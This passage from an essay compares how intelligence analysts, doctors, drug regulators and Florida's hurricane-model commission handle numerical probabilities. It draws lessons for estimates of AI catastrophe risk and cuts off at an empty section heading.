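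The same method worked for intelligence. A scale built from the answers of 34 Canadian analysts matched 79 percent of judgments by 27 British analysts, compared with 53 percent for the American official scale and 56 percent for the British one. On average, the Canadians said "remote chance" best described a probability of 23 percent, and the British said 17 percent, but Directive 203 uses "remote" for 1 to 5 percent. An analyst who wants to report a 1 percent chance therefore can't rely on the word, even with other analysts. Ho and colleagues recommend combining phrases with numbers, and narrowing the range when the evidence allows it, for example by writing "very likely" with 90–95 percent beside it.

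### Small probabilities and AI catastrophe

Most of this research concerns ordinary events with probabilities well above 1 percent. The chance that the hostages were at the suspected location ranged from 50 to 80 percent, and the tournament's forecasts were made 76 days ahead on average. The Canadian analysts' numerical scale had nothing between 0 and 10 percent. Success on these tasks does not show that anyone can estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster decades away, or that officials would respond sensibly to such an estimate.

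The tournament offers some evidence about small probabilities. When Friedman and colleagues rounded every forecast between 0 and 14 percent to 7 percent, the penalty on the median question rose by 32 percent for superforecasters but fell by 0.5 percent for forecasters as a whole. On a typical question, superforecasters' distinctions between small probabilities were informative, but those of forecasters as a whole added nothing. It would be useful to know which group AI experts resemble.

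Methods that improve average accuracy can also hide the risk of a rare disaster. Rounding the superforecasters' 0.38 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100 to Directive 203's nearest band would change it to 3 percent, the midpoint of "remote". The stated risk would be eight times as high, but even if 0.38 percent were exactly right, the expected Brier penalty would rise by less than 0.001. Mandel and Barnes's correction for underconfidence lowers small probabilities instead. It made the Canadian forecasts much better calibrated by moving them away from 50 percent, but its practical version turned 10 percent into zero, so a government that applied it to Evan Hubinger's estimate would erase the warning.

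Experiments on how people react to warnings about AI have mostly varied the argument rather than the probability. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that, of the themes tested on 1,063 people, existential risk was the least effective at mobilising them, and risks to jobs and children were the most effective. People can accept that a risk is real without wanting to campaign about it, so this result is only weak evidence of whether they believed the warnings.

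*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of a more receptive audience, at a Harvard talk in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Eighty-nine attendees answered the same survey before and after the talk. Afterwards, their median probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment was 70 percent. This figure is a poor guide to public opinion because the respondents had chosen to attend and "unimpeded" rules out safeguards that might lower the risk.

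The organisation AI Impacts came closer to testing the effect of a number. In its study *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, participants gave their probability of an AI catastrophe and read arguments that AI is dangerous. The argument from expert opinion did worst, and people who read it tended to lower their estimates. A comment on the LessWrong forum's version of the study suggests that this happened because the argument said experts put the risk at around 5 percent, and many participants had started higher. If that is right, Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" might reassure someone who had guessed 30 percent and alarm someone who had guessed 1 percent. The commenter proposed repeating the experiment with the opinions of particular experts whose estimates differ widely, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun.

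## Medicine: side effects, heart risk and prognosis

Doctors and drug regulators use numerical probabilities for some tasks and avoid them for others. They publish figures for how often a drug causes side effects, and they calculate a patient's chance of a heart attack. But many doctors are reluctant to estimate how long a dying patient will live, and the US drug regulator won't reduce a drug's benefits and risks to a single score. The doctors accept that the patient is dying, and the regulator accepts that drugs can do harm, so disbelief in the risk can't explain why they avoid numbers in these cases.

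### Side effects

Medicines sold in the European Union come with a leaflet that groups side effects by frequency. The European Commission defines the terms in its guideline on the product information that companies write for doctors:

| Term | Patients affected | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | 1 in 10 or more | 10% or more |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1–10% |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 0.1–1% |
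| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.01–0.1% |
| Very rare | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | Below 0.01% |

Three of the five bands lie below 1 percent, where the American intelligence agencies' scale has no terms. Drug companies can make such fine distinctions because they count side effects in thousands of patients. Under the guideline, they should pool their trials, preferably those that compared the drug with a placebo. If two sources support different bands, companies should normally choose the higher frequency. They may not base the band on how many reports doctors and patients happen to send in. When the data don't support any estimate, they can write "not known", much as Sherman Kent kept "possible" for events whose odds analysts couldn't estimate.

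Companies can assign a band to a side effect that never occurred in a trial. If a drug harms a proportion p of patients, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is about 5 percent when p is 3/n, so a higher p would probably have produced at least one case. In the guideline's example, doctors report a new reaction after a drug goes on sale, though none of the 3,600 people in its studies had it. The risk is unlikely to exceed 3 in 3,600, or 1 in 1,200, so the company should call the reaction "rare".

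The absence of an AI catastrophe so far doesn't put a similar upper limit on the risk, because future AI systems may differ from today's far more than future patients differ from those in a trial.

Patients greatly overestimate the risks that the official terms describe. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 27 studies of the information that regulators require. In one, 120 patients taking statins estimated how likely a side effect was. Those who read "common" estimated 34.2 percent on average, while those who read the equivalent number estimated 8.1 percent. For "rare", the averages were 18.0 and 2.1 percent. Officially, "rare" means at most 0.1 percent, so even the patients who saw a number overestimated the risk at least twentyfold on average.

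Other experiments had similar results. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined ten trials, all by two British groups. On average, people's estimates of the chance of a side effect were 35 percentage points higher when they read "common" instead of a number, and 10 points higher when they read "rare". People who saw numbers were also more willing to take the drug, by 0.9 points on a six-point scale for common side effects and 0.4 for rare ones. But most participants were imagining that they had been prescribed the drug, and in the trials that reported it, only 9 to 50 percent of those given a number repeated it correctly.

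The mismatch also appears when people translate frequencies into words. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, participants had to choose the official term for a given frequency. For a side effect that affects 1 in 200 people, 45 percent chose "common" and only 29 percent chose the correct term, "uncommon".

People do understand which terms mean a side effect is more likely. Webster, Weinman and Rubin (2017), in *How does the side-effect information in patient information leaflets*, asked 1,003 adults in England how likely they were to get side effects. About 45 percent thought a "common" side effect was likely or very likely, compared with 6 percent for a "rare" one. But the terms still give patients a poor idea of how often each side effect happens.

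European regulators now recommend printing the word and the number together, for example "common: may affect up to 1 in 10 people". Büchter and colleagues thought this might be the best compromise for a mixed audience, though their results favoured numbers alone. Yang and colleagues describe a later trial with 339 people, in which adding the word to a numerical range raised the estimate for every side effect tested. This is compatible with the experiments on intelligence reports, which tested the reverse and found that adding a range in brackets to a phrase helped readers understand it. Together, the findings suggest that a number alone is best, followed by both together, then a word alone.

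Regulators adopted numbers on leaflets because readers understand them better, without proof that patients would be safer. Yang and colleagues found no comparative study showing that better leaflets led to fewer medication errors or less harm from drugs.

### Heart risk

A number can also mislead if it leaves out the starting risk. In 1995, British doctors received letters warning that newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100 percent, and the media reported the same figure. Many women stopped taking the pill, and many unwanted pregnancies and abortions followed. The extra risk was 0.014 percent, or about 1 in 7,000, according to Büchter and colleagues. The 100 percent figure was accurate, but women couldn't judge from it how much danger they were in. The European Commission's guideline now says that companies describing how well a drug works should not give relative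 risks without absolute figures.

Doctors who try to prevent heart disease start by estimating a patient's absolute risk, which is the chance of developing cardiovascular disease, such as a heart attack or stroke, within ten years. They use a score such as QRISK in Britain or PREVENT in the United States. Researchers build a score from the records of a large group of people who don't yet have the disease. They note each person's age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and other risk factors, then find out who became ill in the following years. They use a statistical model to estimate how much each factor contributed.

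A common formula for a patient's ten-year risk of disease is R = 1 − S^h, where S is the proportion of people with average risk factors who stay free of the disease for ten years, and h is the patient's rate of disease divided by the average rate. If S is 0.95, the average person has a 5 percent risk. A patient whose blood pressure and smoking double the rate has a risk of 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent.

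Researchers then test the score on people whose records they didn't use to build it. They check whether those who became ill had higher scores than those who didn't, and whether the score is well calibrated. QRISK's developers built it from the records of some English general practices and tested it on records from other practices. The American Heart Association used data on more than 6 million adults for PREVENT, which it published in 2023.

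Even a risk score based on counting cases can become inaccurate when conditions change. After American cardiologists adopted a new heart-risk score in 2013, critics showed that it overestimated risk in several more recent groups of patients. Heart disease had become less common since researchers collected the original data. PREVENT, a later score based on newer data, gives most people a lower estimate. The critics could show the error because they could compare the scores of tens of thousands of people with how many of them became ill.

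#### From a risk to a treatment

Suppose a patient has a 10 percent risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years, and a statin would lower it to 7.5 percent. The relative reduction is 25 percent, and the absolute reduction is 2.5 percentage points. The number needed to treat is 1 ÷ 0.025, or 40. If 40 such people take the drug for ten years, one avoids a heart attack or stroke, three have one anyway, and 36 would have stayed well without the drug.

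The same drug helps high-risk patients more. With a 20 percent starting risk, the number needed to treat is 20, and with a 2 percent risk it is 200. Guideline writers have to decide at what level of risk the benefit becomes too small to justify the cost and side effects.

Whether to take a drug to prevent heart attacks and strokes depends on how a person values the outcomes. If p is the starting risk, r the relative reduction, B the harm of a heart attack or stroke, and C the burden of taking the drug, treatment is worthwhile when p × r × B is greater than C. Someone who considers a heart attack 40 times as bad as ten years of daily pills should take a drug that reduces the risk by a quarter if their risk is above 10 percent. For someone who minds the pills half as much, the threshold is 5 percent. Cohort data can supply p and clinical trials can supply r, but no data can determine how much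 a person should mind taking pills.

Guideline writers have changed their thresholds several times. In 2014 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidelines for England, lowered the ten-year risk at which doctors should offer statins from 20 to 10 percent. Statins had become much cheaper, which lowered C. Some prominent doctors objected that the change would turn millions of healthy people into patients, and questioned the evidence on side effects and the panel members' links to drug companies. American guideline writers had chosen 7.5 percent the year before. In 2023 NICE added that doctors shouldn't rule out a statin just because a patient's risk is below 10 percent, if the patient understands the choice and wants the drug.

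In these disputes, both sides could use the same scores to work out how many people a threshold would affect and how many heart attacks it would prevent. They disagreed about side effects and about how many healthy people it was reasonable to treat. A government could set a threshold for AI risk in the same way, but it would have no data to calculate p or r.

Patients can also refuse a statin, which makes an imperfect threshold easier to accept. If the score overestimates their risk, or they hate taking pills, they can ignore the recommendation without affecting anyone else's treatment.

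#### The duty to tell patients

Patients need to know the risks to share in a decision, and doctors who don't disclose them can be held legally liable. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court decided the case of Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes and whose son was severely disabled by complications at birth. Women like her had a 9 to 10 percent risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck. Her obstetrician hadn't mentioned this risk because the chance of serious injury to the baby was very small and she thought women who knew about it would ask for a caesarean.

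The court ruled that doctors must tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant. It added that percentages alone can't settle which risks those are, because the severity of the harm and the patient's circumstances also matter. The law therefore sets no percentage below which doctors may stay silent. A 1 percent chance of catastrophe would easily count as significant under such a rule, even if officials doubted the exact figure.

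### Prognosis

Doctors are much less comfortable telling patients how long they are likely to live. Nicholas Christakis, a doctor and sociologist, described in the 1990s how doctors avoid predicting survival, partly because they fear being wrong and partly because they worry that a gloomy prediction will take away hope and help bring about the patient's death. A prognosis, unlike a side-effect frequency, is about one particular person. If the median survival is six months, half the patients will die sooner and some may live for years, and the doctor usually can't say which group a patient belongs to.

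When doctors do predict, they tend to be too optimistic, according to *Development, implementation, and prospective validation of a model to predict 60-day end-of-life*. They may not realise this. In a Dutch survey, *Physicians' perspectives on estimating and communicating prognosis in palliative care*, most doctors said they could adequately estimate when a patient had limited time left, but the survey did not compare their predictions with what happened.

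Some doctors avoid numbers by asking themselves the Surprise Question, "Would I be surprised if this patient died within the next year?" A doctor who answers "no" can start discussing the patient's wishes without giving a probability. The Dutch doctors who used it were more likely to say they were good at recognising patients with less than a year to live, but this too was self-reported.

An American trial called SUPPORT, the Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments, tested whether giving doctors good estimates would improve care, and reported its results in 1995. The researchers had built a model that estimated a seriously ill hospital patient's chance of surviving for 180 days. According to *Rough set theory based prognostic classification models for hospice referral*, the model used ten measurements of the patient's physical condition along with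 diagnosis, age, time in hospital, cancer and neurological function. The SUPPORT data covered 9,105 patients, and the researchers knew whether each had survived for 180 days.

In the trial, doctors received these estimates for their patients, and nurses helped patients and families plan care in advance. *Improving hospital-based end of life care processes and outcomes* reports no significant improvement in whether doctors and patients agreed about resuscitation, how soon doctors wrote do-not-resuscitate orders, how much pain patients had, or how much hospital care they used.

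SUPPORT is strong evidence that good numbers alone don't change decisions, because its model was based on outcome data that no AI forecaster has. The numbers may still have been useful, since doctors might have used them if hospitals had organised care differently. *Time-Limited Trials Among Critically Ill Patients With Advanced Medical Illnesses* reports one hypothesis, that SUPPORT's researchers didn't do enough to change the wider system in which doctors worked. The paper adds that even when everyone understands the prognosis, they often remain unsure whether intensive care is appropriate, and most intensive care units then continue aggressive treatment by default.

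A comparison with heart risk supports this explanation. When a patient has a 10 percent QRISK score, the doctor knows that the guideline recommends offering a statin. Doctors who saw a 30 percent chance of surviving 180 days had no similar rule, and had to begin a painful conversation about what the patient wanted. A smaller trial covered in the same review as SUPPORT suggests that such conversations can help. When trained facilitators discussed future care with older hospital patients, doctors followed the patients' wishes more often, and patients and carers had less stress, anxiety and depression.

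A minister who receives a 10 percent estimate of AI catastrophe is in much the same position as the SUPPORT doctors. A better estimate may change little unless the government has already decided what to do at a given level of risk.

### Drug approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must decide whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. It has plenty of data on the drugs, but declines to reduce its decisions to a calculation. In 2007 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, urged it to weigh benefits and risks more systematically, and in 2012 Congress required it to adopt a structured method.

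The FDA chose a table in which its reviewers describe the disease, the existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how doctors could manage them. For each, they write the evidence and uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in another. They then explain in words whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Eggers, Krishnamurti and Fischhoff (2026) point out in *Applied behavioral and decision sciences* that the two columns separate scientific facts from value judgments.

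In *Structured Approach to Benefit-Risk Assessment in Drug Regulatory Decision-Making* (2013), the FDA decided against a standard method of giving each benefit and risk a numerical weight and adding them up. It argued that the weights would rest on judgments that are "at best debatable and at worst arbitrary", and that a complex model would hide those judgments from people who wanted to understand the decision. The FDA added that such models suit yes-or-no decisions, while many drug approvals come with conditions, such as monitoring patients for a particular side effect.

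The FDA objected to numerical weights, not to numbers in general. It wanted reviewers to be "as quantitative as possible" about the evidence, including how often each benefit and harm occurs. It noted that two experts can agree on all the facts about a drug and still disagree about whether the risks are acceptable. A single score would make that disagreement look like a difference in measurement.

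#### The critics' reply

Angelis and Phillips, in *Advancing structured decision-making in drug regulation at the FDA and EMA* (2020), reply that regulators weigh benefits against risks whether or not they write down the weights. People can keep only about five to nine pieces of information in mind at once, so an expert comparing a dozen effects may focus on one or two. Angelis and Phillips also cite a 1996 analysis of 136 studies, which found that experts' predictions beat simple statistical formulas in only about 5 percent of them.

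That last point is weaker than it looks. Researchers could tell which predictions were better because they knew what had happened to the patients. But no later event can show whether a stroke is three or five times as bad as a serious bleed, so a formula that combines such judgments consistently can still be wrong.

Their main example comes from the European Medicines Agency (EMA). In 2011 its assessors couldn't agree on whether to approve belimumab, the first new drug for lupus in 56 years. They agreed that the benefits were modest but disagreed about safety. Five experts spent a day building a model, with one of the paper's two authors as facilitator. They compared two doses and a placebo on nine effects, scored each option from 0 to 100 on each effect, and gave each effect a weight. The weight reflected how much the difference between the best and worst options mattered to patients. Multiplying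 the scores by the weights and adding them up gave each option a total:

| Effects included in the model | 10 mg | 1 mg | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine effects | 38 | 42 | 40 |
| Without "potential serious adverse events" | 46 | 33 | 33 |

With all nine effects, the three totals were so close that a slight change in one weight could put a different option in first place. The weight for potential serious adverse events, such as tumours, made the most revealing difference. None had occurred in the trials, and when the experts set that weight to zero, the higher dose clearly came first. Three months later the EMA's committee recommended approval, although it hadn't seen the model. (Angelis and Phillips elsewhere give the higher dose's lead over the lower one as 6 points, which doesn't match the 13 points between their own totals.)

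The example supports both sides. The model showed exactly where the experts disagreed, as Angelis and Phillips wanted. But the ranking depended on the weight given to a harm that nobody had observed, the kind of debatable judgment that worried the FDA. Setting that weight to zero was also questionable, because the absence of a rare side effect in a trial shows only that its frequency is probably below some limit. In the AI debate, the disagreement is entirely about an unobserved harm, and giving that harm no weight would mean assuming the sceptics are right.

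Neither the FDA nor the EMA requires models of this kind, so Chisholm, Sharry and Phillips (2022) go too far in *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Benefit-Risk Analysis by National Regulatory Authorities* when they write that both agencies have "embraced" them. According to *Vaccine Liability in the Light of Covid-19*, an EMA project recommended using words for most drugs and numerical models for difficult cases, but the agency did not make the models compulsory because of questions about how to use them and communicate their results.

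The FDA has moved some way towards its critics' position. In 2019 it considered whether to approve the anti-clotting drug ticagrelor for people who had not yet had a heart attack or stroke. The trial suggested the drug caused more harmful events, such as major bleeding, than it prevented. Because these events differ in severity, the FDA's analysts asked the reviewers to weight them. Eggers and colleagues report that this made the team re-examine some important uncertainties and become more confident in approving the drug. Eggers is a former FDA official and this is the agency's side, but the case shows the FDA will use numerical weights when a simple count would mislead.

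The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) describes the agency's final decision as "a qualitative, subjective judgment" that extra numerical analysis can inform but not determine. A government could likewise use an estimate of AI risk as evidence without being bound by it.

The FDA also has to decide for people who disagree about which risks are worth taking. It may refuse a drug that would do more harm than good across all patients, even if some of them understand the danger and want the drug anyway. If it can identify the patients who would benefit most, it can approve the drug for them alone and leave the decision to them and their doctors. A government can't divide the risk of an AI catastrophe this way, because people who refuse the risk would be exposed to it too.

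## Hurricane insurance: simulated losses under public review

Hurricane insurers have to set prices for losses larger than any they have paid, so they cannot estimate how often such losses occur by counting past cases, as drug companies can with side effects in thousands of patients. Since the 1990s, insurers have used catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of years of storms to estimate how often losses of each size will occur. A public commission in Florida reviews these models and has accepted many of them. But in 2007 its reviewers objected to a model whose storm rates came from averaging the opinions of a few scientists.

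### Pricing from past claims

Insurers traditionally set next year's premiums from recent claims. In the mid-1980s Karen Clark, a researcher at the insurer Commercial Union, explained in *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management* why this fails for catastrophes. Severe hurricanes are so rare that a place can change completely between one and the next. Hurricane Alicia cost insurers more than $675 million in 1983. In 1950 the same storm would have cost far less, even after adjusting for inflation, because the Houston area had fewer insured buildings. When Clark wrote, a repeat of the hurricane that struck New York and New England in 1938 could have cost insurers $6 billion.

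Quiet years made the problem worse because coastal business looked profitable, and insurers competing for it could push the catastrophe portion of the premium down to zero. After a disaster, an insurer with unusually heavy losses couldn't raise its prices enough to recover them, because its competitors would undercut it. Insurers could try to exclude the risk from their policies instead of pricing it, but Clark expected legislators to stop them if the whole industry did so.

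She simulated the storms instead of extrapolating from the losses. Housing changes quickly, but she assumed that the number and strength of hurricanes followed stable probability distributions, which she could estimate from weather records going back to 1900. Twenty years later, the dispute in Florida was about that assumption.

### How a catastrophe model works

Clark's model simulated one year at a time, in these steps:

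1. It drew the number of hurricanes that reach the US coast that year at random, from a distribution fitted to the records for 1900 to 1978.
2. It chose where each hurricane comes ashore. Some stretches of coast had no recorded hurricane, but Clark didn't treat their risk as zero. She added records of weaker tropical storms and averaged each stretch with its neighbours.
3. It drew the storm's central pressure, size, forward speed and direction, within limits that meteorologists considered possible.
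4. It moved the storm inland and calculated the wind speed in each postal district, which depends on the distance from the storm's centre and the hours since landfall.
5. It converted wind speed into damage, using engineering studies and the age and construction of the buildings.
6. It applied the damage to the value of the insured property and added up the insurer's loss.

The model repeated this for 2,000 simulated years. Some had losses larger than any on record, because the model could simulate severe storms in heavily built-up areas that no such storm had hit. For one set of properties worth $7.2 billion, the average loss was $9 million a year. There was a 20 percent chance of losing more than $10 million in a year and a 1 percent chance of losing more than $118 million.

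In an invented example, an insurer covers 1,000 identical houses in a coastal town, each worth $300,000. Owners pay the first $6,000 of any damage. The insurer's model simulates 10,000 years, none with more than one hurricane in the town.

| Simulated years | Wind in the town | Damage per house | Insurer pays per house | Insurer's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,300 | No hurricane | None | Nothing | Nothing |
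| 600 | 80 mph | 3%, or $9,000 | $3,000 | $3 million |
| 80 | 115 mph | 12%, or $36,000 | $30,000 | $30 million |
| 20 | 150 mph | 42%, or $126,000 | $120,000 | $120 million |

The average annual loss is (600 × 3 + 80 × 30 + 20 × 120) ÷ 10,000 = $0.66 million, or $660 per house. The insurer has to charge at least that much to break even on hurricanes in the long run. Losses exceed $20 million in 100 of the 10,000 years, a 1 percent chance in any year, and exceed $100 million in 20 of them, a 0.2 percent chance. The insurer can use these figures to work out how much money it needs to survive a bad year, or how much reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to buy.

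Past claims could badly mislead this insurer. There is about a 60 percent chance (0.99⁵⁰) that 50 years pass without either of the stronger storms. An insurer that based its prices on those years would count only the weak storms and charge about $180 per house. It would collect $9 million over the 50 years, and a single 150 mph storm would then cost it $120 million.

### Hurricane Andrew

In 1987 Clark founded the company later known as AIR Worldwide to sell catastrophe models. Insurers were making money and had suffered few catastrophes, and Clark says in Bermuda:Re+ILS's *Karen Clark* that her company had to spend months explaining why insurers could trust the models. PropertyCasualty360's *Through His Eyes* (2012) reports that the industry based its worst case for Florida on Hurricane Hugo, which had cost insurers about $4 billion in 1989. Clark said that insurers "tended to look at what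 just happened versus what could happen."

Hurricane Andrew hit South Florida on 24 August 1992, the first major hurricane to strike the state in 17 years. AIR ran its model on the storm and faxed its clients an estimate of $13 billion in insured losses. Bill Churney, an AIR executive, told Business Insurance (2012) that the clients' reactions ranged from "skepticism to outrage". "We were questioning ourselves," Clark recalled in Insurance Journal's *30 Years After Hurricane Andrew, Karen Clark Affirmed Her Models* (2022).

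Hurricane Andrew's final bill was $15.5 billion, and 11 insurance companies became insolvent, according to AIR Worldwide's *Twenty-Five Years After Hurricane Andrew, AIR Analyzes the Impact*. The insolvencies left nearly 25,000 claims totaling $500 million unpaid, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Lawmakers Must Be Careful in Managing Hurricane Risk* (2007). Churney said the industry had not thought losses of this size possible. But Clark's paper had already cited researchers who estimated that catastrophes could cost insurers more than $14 billion in a year.

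Insurers, reinsurers, rating agencies and regulators then adopted the models, led by new reinsurers in Bermuda. Fortune's *A New Way to Bet on Disasters* (1997) contrasts the Bermuda reinsurers' simulations with the rules of thumb that insurers had mostly used before Hurricane Andrew.

Andrew was a good test of only part of the model. AIR knew where the storm had gone and how strong it was, so its estimate tested how well the model calculated damage from wind and insured loss from damage. It did not test the model's estimate of how often such storms occur, which an insurer also needs to set a premium. One storm isn't enough to tell whether its annual probability was 1 in 20 or 1 in 200. The industry had good reason to trust the models more after Andrew, but it still had little evidence about the probabilities of the largest losses.

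Insurers also had an obvious use for the numbers, whereas doctors in the SUPPORT trial received survival estimates without a rule for acting on them. An insurer can use its average annual loss to adjust premiums and its 1-in-100-year loss to decide whether to buy more reinsurance. If it ignores accurate estimates, it may go bankrupt.

### Florida's commission

Homeowners pay for these estimates through their premiums, but the companies that build the models keep many details secret. In 1995 the Florida legislature created a commission to review the models because it considered reliable projections necessary for premiums to be "neither excessive nor inadequate".

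The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology has twelve seats, according to its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025). One belongs to the state's insurance consumer advocate, and three go to the heads of emergency management, the state-backed insurer Citizens and the fund that reimburses insurers after hurricanes. Three are for actuaries, who calculate insurance risks, and only one of them works for an insurance company. The other five are for university experts in insurance finance, statistics, computer design, meteorology and structural engineering.

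In November 2025 five of the twelve seats were vacant, including those for meteorology and statistics, a serious gap in a body whose authority depends on expertise. However, a separate "professional team" does much of the detailed checking, and its eleven specialists included three meteorologists and two statisticians.

Modelling companies must publish a long account of how their model works. For each random feature of the storms, they state which probability distribution they used, which years of data it came from and how well it fits. They compare the model's losses with what insurers paid after hurricanes such as Ian in 2022. They list the losses that, according to the model, insurers have between a 1 in 5 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding in any year, and name the inputs that contribute most to the uncertainty.

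Companies show their trade secrets to the professional team on site and to commission members in closed meetings. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Professional Team Report* (2025) on Moody's, which now owns RMS, records a four-day visit in March 2025. Members may vote only in public, by roll call, and a model has to meet every standard to be accepted. The commission accepted the Moody's model in June 2025, which allowed insurers to use it when they applied for residential rates, according to Mixides (2025), in *Moody's releases Version 25 of North Atlantic Hurricane Models for insurance applications*.

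The law requires the commission to decide whether models are accurate and reliable, but does not define either word. The commission takes "accurate" to mean that a model meets the commission's standards, and says the word can't mean that the model "conforms exactly to known facts". It takes "reliable" to mean that the model gives statistically similar results each time, without known bias. Nobody can check a 1-in-10,000-year loss against experience, so the commission judges how the modellers arrived at it.

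Florida insurers must now estimate hurricane losses in their rate applications using methods or models that the commission has accepted, without adjusting them. According to the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Report of Activities* (2007), insurers could then choose whether to use the commission's findings, and the state regulator could allow a model that the commission had rejected.

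### The RMS forecast

Until 2006, Risk Management Solutions (RMS), one of the leading modelling companies, based its storm rates on the long-run historical average. After the destructive hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005, it switched to forecasting the next five years. Robert Muir-Wood, its chief research officer, argued that the average works only "if the underlying climatology is stable". In Institutional Investor's *RMS Estimates 40% Increase in Modelled Hurricane Losses*, he said that RMS had consulted outside scientists because its view "would be less credible if we said it on our own."

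St. John (2010), in *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model*, reconstructed the consultation from interviews and records. In October 2005, six weeks after Hurricane Katrina, RMS met four scientists in a Bermuda hotel room for about four hours. It asked them how many hurricanes would form from 2006 to 2010, how many would reach land, how many would hit the Caribbean and how long the trend would last. The scientists gave four different estimates, all above the historical average, and RMS took the mean. The expected number of major hurricanes striking the United States rose from 0.63 to 0.90 a year.

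RMS presented the result as a scientific consensus from a structured debate. Jim Elsner, one of the four, said, "We were just winging it." He had wanted to discuss where the storms would go, because his research suggested that activity would shift north towards the Carolinas. He recalled the facilitator saying there wasn't time. RMS assigned most of the increase to Florida. Another participant, Kerry Emanuel, later questioned whether anyone could make a credible five-year prediction of major hurricanes. A third, Tom Knutson, said he would give the same assessment again.

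A change from 0.63 to 0.90 is an increase of 43 percent. If the two stronger storms in the invented town became 43 percent more frequent, the average annual loss would rise from $660 to about $866 per house. Claims Journal (2006) reported that average losses in RMS's model rose by 40 percent across Florida, the Gulf Coast and the Southeast.

Insurers began using the numbers before RMS had finished the model. In December 2005 the rating agency A.M. Best decided to test insurers' finances by simulating two 1-in-100-year hurricanes in a row under the new forecast. According to St. John, the industry needed another $82 billion to pass. State Farm added $1.5 billion to its potential hurricane losses, bought more reinsurance and raised its Florida rates by 47 percent. Clark, whose company competed with RMS, had urged A.M. Best not to rush into using an untested model.

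#### Florida's objections

RMS submitted the five-year model for review in 2007. The professional team told RMS that the model would not meet the standards, and the company withdrew it in May, before the commission could vote. In a draft report described by St. John, the reviewers said that the change failed tests of credibility and bias, and questioned how RMS had chosen the scientists and why there were so few. RMS had held a second panel with seven scientists in October 2006, but commission member Howard Eagelfeld still said that the reviewers "had uncertainties" about the meteorologists, according to Insurance Journal's *RMS withdraws 5-year hurricane model from Fla* (2007).

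Even a better panel might not have won approval for RMS's five-year rates. According to Hays (2007), in *RMS Revised Storm Model Gets Florida Okay*, RMS explained that the standards required a historical average and did not allow a forecast. RMS replaced the five-year rates with the average since 1900, and the commission accepted the revised model in June. RMS still recommended the five-year rates to its clients for managing their risks.

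The commission could keep the forecast out of the models it accepted, but it had no authority over reinsurers in Bermuda, where the five-year model was still dominant in 2010. Florida insurers passed the cost of reinsurance on to homeowners.

RMS's chief executive, Hemant Shah, accused Florida of suppressing a credible view of the risk to keep insurance affordable. Robert Hartwig, an economist at an insurance industry institute, told Claims Journal (2007) that the state was in "wholesale denial over hurricanes". Consumer groups replied that the forecast gave insurers an excuse to raise prices. Both sides had motives beyond accuracy, since higher estimates supported higher premiums and Florida's politicians answer to the voters who pay those premiums. The written objections are therefore more informative than either side's accusations.

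#### What happened next

RMS's forecast implied at least 11 hurricane landfalls in the United States from 2006 to 2010. There were four, none of them in Florida. RMS replied that one quiet five-year period doesn't disprove a forecast.

A rough calculation largely supports that reply. If hurricanes strike independently, the number in five years follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of random events. With an expected number of 11, the chance of four or fewer is 1.5 percent. With nine, which matches the 1.8 a year in Clark's first model, it is still only about 5.5 percent. Exactly four landfalls are about three times as likely under the long-run average of nine as under RMS's forecast of 11. That is evidence against the forecast, but not enough to settle the question for someone who had good reason to believe it.

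RMS also changed how it consulted experts. In October 2008 an experienced statistician asked seven scientists to rank 39 storm models by each distributing 30 tiddlywinks among them. Pielke (2010), who took part, criticises the exercise in *$82 Billion Prediction*. He later ranked the same models with a random number generator and got nearly the same forecast. The scientists' judgments had made little difference because RMS had already determined most of the answer by choosing the 39 models. A formal procedure for consulting experts can't correct a bias in the options if the organisers control them.

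The new forecast was 0.8 major hurricanes a year, which removed more than a third of the original increase. A reinsurance broker told St. John that many companies had quickly adopted the higher figure but disregarded the lower one.

### Why reviewers accepted the simulation

The professional team did not reject all expert judgment. Clark's first model had relied on it to limit storm strength, smooth coastal records and link wind to damage. The commission also allowed models to assign probabilities to losses that had never happened. Within about two months, RMS failed with a five-year forecast and then succeeded with a historical average, and the company itself described the storm rate as the difference between the two.

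Reviewers could examine each judgment in the accepted version separately. Engineers could test the damage estimates against claims after each hurricane, and meteorologists could compare simulated landfalls with more than a century of records. Reviewers had much less to examine in the Bermuda panel's figure of 0.90. They could ask who had taken part and how RMS had combined the answers, but couldn't trace the figure back to shared data or a single theory.

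The historical average was easier to check, but not necessarily more accurate. It treats every year since 1900 as part of the same reference class, which is wrong if the climate has changed. The commission's 2025 standards now allow forward-looking estimates. Modellers can adjust the historical record for climate change if they justify the adjustment from current scientific literature and show their landfall rates with and without it.

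A p(doom) resembles the Bermuda figure more than the accepted simulation, although surveys about AI catastrophe use far more experts than RMS did and some publish the participants' reasons. The estimate is based mainly on opinions about the future, and no claims data exist to test any part of the calculation. Florida's reviewers objected to such a figure for hurricanes, which scientists understand much better than they understand future AI systems.

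### Disagreement between accepted models

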